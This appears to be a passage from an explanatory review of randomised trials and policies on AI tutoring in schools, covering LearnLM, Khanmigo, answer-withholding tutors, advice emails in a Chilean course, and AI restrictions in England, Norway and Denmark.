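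*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compares AI with human tutors in a trial of 165 students at five British secondary schools who used the mathematics platform Eedi. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat. Either a human tutor wrote the replies, or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them and a human tutor checked them before sending. The tutors approved 76% of these drafts with no edits or only tiny ones.

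After sessions with LearnLM, an AI tutor supervised by human tutors, students solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% after sessions with a human tutor alone. So a supervised AI tutor may do at least as well as a human one. But every student got a tutor, so we can't tell from the trial how much either kind adds to practising alone. The human tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and we don't know how well it would have done without supervision.

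### Hints for stronger and weaker students

The average effect of a guided tutor may hide differences between students. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week trials with 387 high school students learning physics. In the first trial, a system chose the material students had to use. Low achievers who got AI-written hints improved by 0.67 SD, while middle achievers who got the ordinary workbook answers declined by 0.54 SD. High achievers' scores did not improve, and they became worse at planning and monitoring their own study.

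In the second trial, students chose when to ask for AI help. This time high achievers improved by 0.38 SD, while lower achievers became less independent as learners. Perhaps weaker students benefit from hints but don't know when to ask for them, and strong students mainly need to be free to decide when to ask. That would fit the Chinese analytics study, in which students who knew more gained more from a guided chatbot that required them to ask the questions.

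These results are fragile, however. The first trial had only 121 students, and splitting them into three levels of achievement and at least two kinds of help leaves about 20 or fewer in each subgroup. With groups this small and so many possible comparisons, some large differences will appear by chance.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low's trial, the largest and longest so far, covered 18 ordinary middle schools in Tennessee, where students behind in mathematics attend small-group sessions every day. In randomly chosen grades, these students practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. In the other grades, the sessions were the usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software without a chatbot.

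Students in the Khanmigo grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, stresses a higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*: 0.14 SD, an estimate for students who took part for the whole second year. The researchers calculated it by dividing that year's average effect (0.084 SD) by the share of students still in the remedial sessions (61%). This assumes that students who had left the sessions no longer benefited from them. If they still benefited, 0.14 SD is too high.

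No group used Khan Academy without the chatbot, so neither figure shows that the chatbot helped. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without a chatbot found about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it best. The exercises alone could therefore account for the whole gain.

### Students who ignore the tutor

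Khanmigo is unlikely to have made much difference, because students rarely used it. Nearly all of the 563 students whose messages the researchers analysed tried it at least once, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Most of the messages showed little thought. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were messages such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were unrelated to mathematics. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the bare answers are hard to interpret, because a student who replies "60" to a tutor's question may have thought about it carefully.

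The trial can't show whether students ignored Khanmigo because it wouldn't give them answers, since no group had a chatbot that did. Other evidence is mixed. Students in Turkey spent slightly longer with the guided tutor than with the ordinary chatbot, while the Chinese students used the guided version less often. Maier and colleagues cite a study of schoolchildren learning English in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system.

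Low use also affects other kinds of AI tutors. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study of a literacy tutor for young children in two poor American school districts. Children were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, said the children never used the tutor enough for the study to find out whether it works. Assigning human tutors to encourage the children increased use but didn't raise achievement.

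Making the chatbot easier to reach doesn't seem to be enough to get students to use it. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically, and the share of sessions in which students sent a message did not noticeably change. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo becomes active during practice without students having to ask. Asher and colleagues favour this approach, and their tutor started the conversation after every mistake. But their participants were paid adults who had to go through the chat to continue, and schoolchildren may just type "idk" until the tutor stops prompting them.

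In a small experiment with one class in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and other colleagues randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the estimated effects were positive but small and very uncertain.

### Giving the answer, with feedback on how students use it

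Maier and colleagues instead left the answers available and showed people how they were using them. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four had the tutor described above, which gave hints unless someone explicitly asked for the answer.

After each problem, two of these groups saw feedback written by a language model. It consisted of three short notes about how the person had used the tutor, what this meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. Someone who had asked for the solution, for example, might be told that they had practised reading the working instead of producing it. The notes never advised anyone to use the tutor less, because the researchers wanted to see what people would choose for themselves.

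Two groups earned points for effort, and one of them also got the feedback. A right answer was worth 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Score on unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
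| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

People with feedback asked for the answer on about 12% of problems on average, compared with about 17% for people without it, and scored between 5 and 6 points higher on the test. The feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for one answer after another. After asking for one answer, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

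The evidence for both effects is borderline. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for an effect in the predicted direction and so make one easier to find. The usual two-sided interval for the effect on test scores includes zero. The feedback screen had a bar running from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant", so some participants may have guessed what result the researchers hoped for. That would matter less if the bar still led them to practise more, but students might stop caring about it after a few weeks.

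The points for effort had no significant effect on requests for the answer or on test scores. They reduced overall use of the tutor, and may have discouraged people from asking for hints as well as answers.

Access to the tutor alone also had no significant effect. But the group with AI scored 3 points lower than the group without it, and a rough calculation from the reported averages gives a plausible range from 11 points lower to 5 points higher. That range includes the 6-point loss in the earlier fraction experiment, so the two results don't conflict.

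There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss here. Only 39% of the people with the plain tutor asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of those in the earlier experiment said they had mainly wanted answers. Having to ask may have put some people off. Maier and colleagues had also warned everyone that they would take the test without AI, and they showed the correct answer after every problem, so people had less reason to ask for it.

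Even with feedback, people who practised with the chatbot scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. Like GPT Tutor in Turkey, the feedback may have prevented a loss.

### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

Students can get a guided tutor without special software. ChatGPT has a study mode, Gemini has Guided Learning and Claude has a learning mode. According to Maier and colleagues, all three ask guiding questions and support the student's own reasoning. If Clara pasted in the cinema problem, such a mode would probably ask what she had tried or what the two unknowns were, whereas the ordinary chatbot would give her the answer, 70.

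None of the trials described here tested these modes. Amanlou and colleagues note that there is still little controlled classroom evidence on whether guidance from such products changes how students use AI and whether they then do better alone. The results for GPT Tutor and the Chinese guided version are encouraging because those tutors, like these modes, relied on instructions to an ordinary model. But the researchers had also prepared GPT Tutor for each exercise, while a study mode has only what the student types in. The lack of preparation was a serious disadvantage in 2023 and probably matters less now that models can solve nearly all school mathematics.

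The larger difference is that the student chooses whether to use the mode. Clara can switch it off, or leave it on and open another chatbot in a new tab. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students could get around an AI teaching assistant's restrictions when an unrestricted assistant was available. Students assigned to GPT Tutor in the Turkish classrooms had no such alternative.

If a study mode removed the 5.4-point loss found in Turkey, but only a third of students kept it on while the rest used the ordinary chatbot, the average loss would still be 3.6 points. It would be higher if the students who kept it on were mostly those who wouldn't have copied answers anyway. That seems likely, since students who want to finish quickly have a reason to switch it off.

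Maier and colleagues suggest that chatbots should guide students by default, without a separate mode, and give the full solution only when asked. Students could still get the answer with one more message, but the experiment suggests that many people won't ask for it, and a student who gets a useful hint first may not need it.

For the same reason, researchers would learn little about a study mode's effect by comparing students who use it with those who don't. A company could instead turn the mode on by default for randomly chosen students, and researchers could compare the exam results of everyone in both groups, including those who switched it off.

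## What can teachers and schools change?

Teaching students how to study with a chatbot has the best evidence of any change a school can make. In a Chilean university course, three emails of advice raised exam grades by about 0.21 standard deviations, though changes in how students used AI may not explain the whole gain. Many teachers are also cutting back homework, and some governments now restrict AI in schools. None of the trials described so far tested either change, so the case for them is indirect.

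### Three emails before an exam

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) describes two randomised experiments in a compulsory econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos built an assistant inside ChatGPT and gave it lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. Every student could open it from the course website.

The first experiment tested whether students do better if more of them use the assistant. Shortly before the midterm exam in September 2025, a randomly chosen third of the students got three emails promoting the assistant, with a link, a sample question and a short video.

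The second experiment tested advice on how to use the assistant. Gallegos drew new groups at random, and about half of the students got three emails in the two days before the final exam, with prompts to paste into the assistant. The first prompt told it to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer, ask three diagnostic questions and then guide the student one step at a time. The second asked for five exam-style questions without solutions, and the assistant would then correct the student's answers. The third asked for a solved exercise, followed by a check of its assumptions, common mistakes and any part that might be wrong.

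| Effect of the emails | Promoting the assistant | Advice on using it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students who used it | +11 points (from 51%) | +11 points (from 49%) |
| Average number of uses | +1.2 (from 1.8) | +1.2 (from 2.9) |
| Usefulness rating, 0 to 10 | +0.5 (from 3.7) | +1.4 (from 3.9) |
| Exam score out of 100 | +0.7 (from 40.9) | +3.5 (from 54.2) |
| Exam grade | +0.05 SD | +0.21 SD |

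The advice also raised the share of students who passed the final exam from 65% to about 77%. For business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from the open questions, and multiple-choice scores hardly changed.

Both sets of emails raised use by the same amount, but only the advice clearly improved grades. Gallegos concludes that learning depends more on how students use the assistant than on whether they use it. Most of the earlier experiments that steered students towards learning with the same AI support this conclusion. His own comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because both estimates are imprecise. The plausible range is −0.17 to 0.28 SD for promoting the assistant and 0.02 to 0.41 SD for the advice, so two equally effective sets of emails could easily have produced this gap by chance. Students also had more at stake in the final exam, since they had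 to pass the course to enter the master's stage of their degree.

It isn't clear why the advice worked. The share of students who said they used the assistant much like a tutor rose only from 62% to 72%. If the whole gain came from those extra students, each would have improved by about 2 standard deviations, which isn't believable. The 62% is also odd, because only 49% of that group said they had used the assistant at all. Some may have been describing other chatbots, which nearly everyone in the group used.

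Students may also have taken the emails as a hint about what to revise for the exam. The emails came from the course coordinators and listed topics such as the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the logit and probit models, while the emails before the midterm had no such list. Researchers could test this by sending all students the list of topics but only half of them the prompts.

About 35% of the comparison group said they had also seen the advice, roughly half of them through other students. So the advice probably had an effect larger than 0.21 SD on students who would otherwise have missed it, and Gallegos estimates 0.39 SD. But everyone in the course could use AI, so the experiments don't show whether even well-advised students learned more than they would have without AI. Sending three emails takes almost no effort, though, so even a gain of 0.1 SD would make them worth sending.

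### Changing homework and tests

The Chilean students had a reason to learn because they had an important exam ahead of them. Homework marks can instead give students a reason to copy. Suppose Anna gets 80 for her homework and 70 in the exam, while Clara copies her homework from a chatbot and gets 100 for it but 60 in the exam. If homework counts for 40% of the grade, Clara finishes ahead, with 76 to Anna's 74. Reducing homework's share to 10% would put Anna ahead, with 71 to Clara's 64.

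Giving less credit for homework makes copying less rewarding, but copying is still the quickest way to finish. Students in the Python experiments often asked for solutions even though the exercises earned them nothing. Some students may also stop doing homework that counts for little of the grade.

Some teachers are changing their assignments. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that teachers across the United States are setting less homework or dropping it altogether. Al Rabanera, who teaches mathematics at a high school in Fullerton, California, no longer sends home problems that students can paste into a chatbot. His students calculate interest and monthly payments in a unit on buying a car, make posters, do design challenges in class and write word problems about their own interests.

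These accounts describe what teachers do, but they don't show whether students learn more. Students may well work harder on something they care about. But a chatbot can calculate car payments or write a word problem about basketball, so making homework personal doesn't stop students from outsourcing it. The design challenges are harder to outsource because Rabanera is in the room.

Dropping homework ends the copying, but students who copied all of it learn no more than before, and students who did the work themselves lose practice. If exam scores in the Chinese county fell mainly because AI users spent less time on homework, a school that drops homework without replacing it would do much the same harm by cutting that time for everyone.

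Schools can avoid this by moving practice into class, where a teacher can see who is stuck. But students in the Chinese county needed about an hour per assignment without AI, so practice in class would have to replace some teaching. Schools could swap the two, so that students read explanations at home and solve problems at school. The Middlebury students learned more when they could use ChatGPT to read up on a new topic, so students might still benefit from AI at home while practicing without it in class. The swap would still fail with students who don't do the reading.

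Schools also need supervised tests, because homework marks can rise while exam scores fall, as they did in the Chinese county. A short weekly test on paper would help teachers notice this early, and recalling the material is itself good practice. The test would also show students whether they can solve the problems alone, which they might otherwise not find out until the end of the year.

In an oral test, a teacher can ask Clara why 120 − a is the number of children, and what she would write if the cinema had sold 150 tickets. If she has only copied the solution, she will struggle to answer. But testing a class of 30 for five minutes each takes two and a half hours, so most teachers could do this only a few times a year.

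Copying and failures fell in the MIT physics courses. This is the closest thing to outcome evidence, but the courses changed so many things at once that it is unclear which changes helped.

### England's standards for school AI products

In England, the government wants suppliers to build some protection into their software. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets safety standards, mainly for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. The department first published them in January 2025 and added standards on cognitive development on 19 January 2026.

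Under the new standards, products should start with hints or partial steps and ask the student to suggest a first step or explain what she understands so far. They should not provide "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples by default", and should show a full solution only "after a genuine learner attempt". Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some effort or require a teacher's approval.

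Products should also report to teachers how often students ask the software to do the work for them. The standards list actions that qualify, such as clicking a button that reveals the solution or pasting text into an answer box. Software can count clicks more reliably than it can judge what a student wanted from a chat message, since researchers have found such messages hard to classify. But a student who wrote her answer in another program and pasted it in would also appear to have outsourced it.

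In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister overstates what the standards can do by claiming that they "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". They are guidance for suppliers to schools, and a student at home can still open an ordinary chatbot.

The standard on worked examples also fits the evidence poorly. Worked examples help beginners most, but the department gives reviewing prior knowledge as its example of a case that may justify an exception.

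### Norway and Denmark restrict AI for younger pupils

On 19 June 2026, Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that pupils in grades 1 to 7 should generally not use generative AI in their schoolwork. These pupils are 6 to 13 years old, and the policy took effect when the school year started in late August, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*. Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI* adds that pupils in grades 8 to 10 may gradually start using AI once their teachers have the necessary expertise. Upper secondary students should learn to use it in preparation for further study and work.

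According to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, Norway's government asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations on AI, and pupils who need AI tools in their lessons will still get them. Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) describes a stricter measure.

Norway's education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, argues that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well (Elster, 2026, *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*). In August she repeated the policy and also asked schools to ban AI glasses (Digi.no, 2026, *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller*).

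On 25 November 2026, Denmark published similar guidelines, which Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026) describes as guidance rather than a general ban. Under the guidelines, pupils should learn about generative AI from grades 4 to 6 but not use it for schoolwork before grade 7, and then only where it helps them learn the subject. In a ministry survey of pupils in grades 6 and 8, 44% used AI for school tasks in class or at home. Of those, 23% (about one in ten of all pupils surveyed) used it to get an answer without solving the task.

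There is little direct evidence for these age limits, because most of the trials described so far tested older students or adults. The ALEKS data showed no detectable change among children in grade 5, perhaps because few of them used ChatGPT. In the Chinese county, lower secondary students lost more than older ones. This finding supports caution with younger pupils, but it casts doubt on allowing AI from grade 7 or 8.

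Støre also cites falling school results as a reason for the policy. But he dates the decline to around 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have started it.

### The debate over restriction

Schools can't control what pupils do at home, where copying is easiest. A classroom ban on AI would have prevented little of the loss in the Chinese county, where students used it for homework. The Norwegian recommendations cover all schoolwork, but teachers can't see who follows them at home. If homework counts towards grades, pupils who break such a rule may gain an advantage over those who follow it.

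Even a rule that pupils can get around can help, because it gives parents a clear standard to enforce and stops schools from handing out the tools themselves. Researchers could estimate how much difference the rule makes by comparing Norwegian pupils just below and just above the grade 8 threshold, although the two groups would also differ in age and teaching.

Under the Nordic approach, pupils still use AI but start later, which some people worry will leave them less prepared for jobs that involve it. But a child who is seven in 2026 won't start work until the mid-2030s at the earliest, and will probably use very different tools by then. The Chilean experiment also suggests that useful advice can fit into three emails, while learning a subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer takes much longer. However, the experiment covered only one set of emails before one exam, so it doesn't show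 that students form good habits. A teenager whose first lesson on AI comes at 14 may also have spent years copying from it at home.

The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) says that the effect of AI on learning depends on how students use it, which is a reason to teach good use as well as restrict bad use. It cites the 2025 round of PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, as confirmation. But PISA can't show that how students use AI affects their learning, because those who use it thoughtfully may be stronger learners anyway.

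Restrictions may also do the most harm to pupils who have nobody else to ask. A pupil whose mother can explain the cinema problem at the kitchen table may lose less than one who has only a chatbot. The harm depends on whether the chatbot helps that pupil learn. In Turkey, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students only during practice. A guided tutor might help such pupils more, but in Tennessee, pupils who were behind in mathematics rarely used theirs.

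Norway's exception for pupils who need AI tools in their lessons doesn't obviously cover a child who has no help at home. A school could offer that child a supervised homework session in the afternoon, where a teacher can answer questions. This would cost far more than a chatbot, but the child would keep the practice that pupils lose when schools drop homework.
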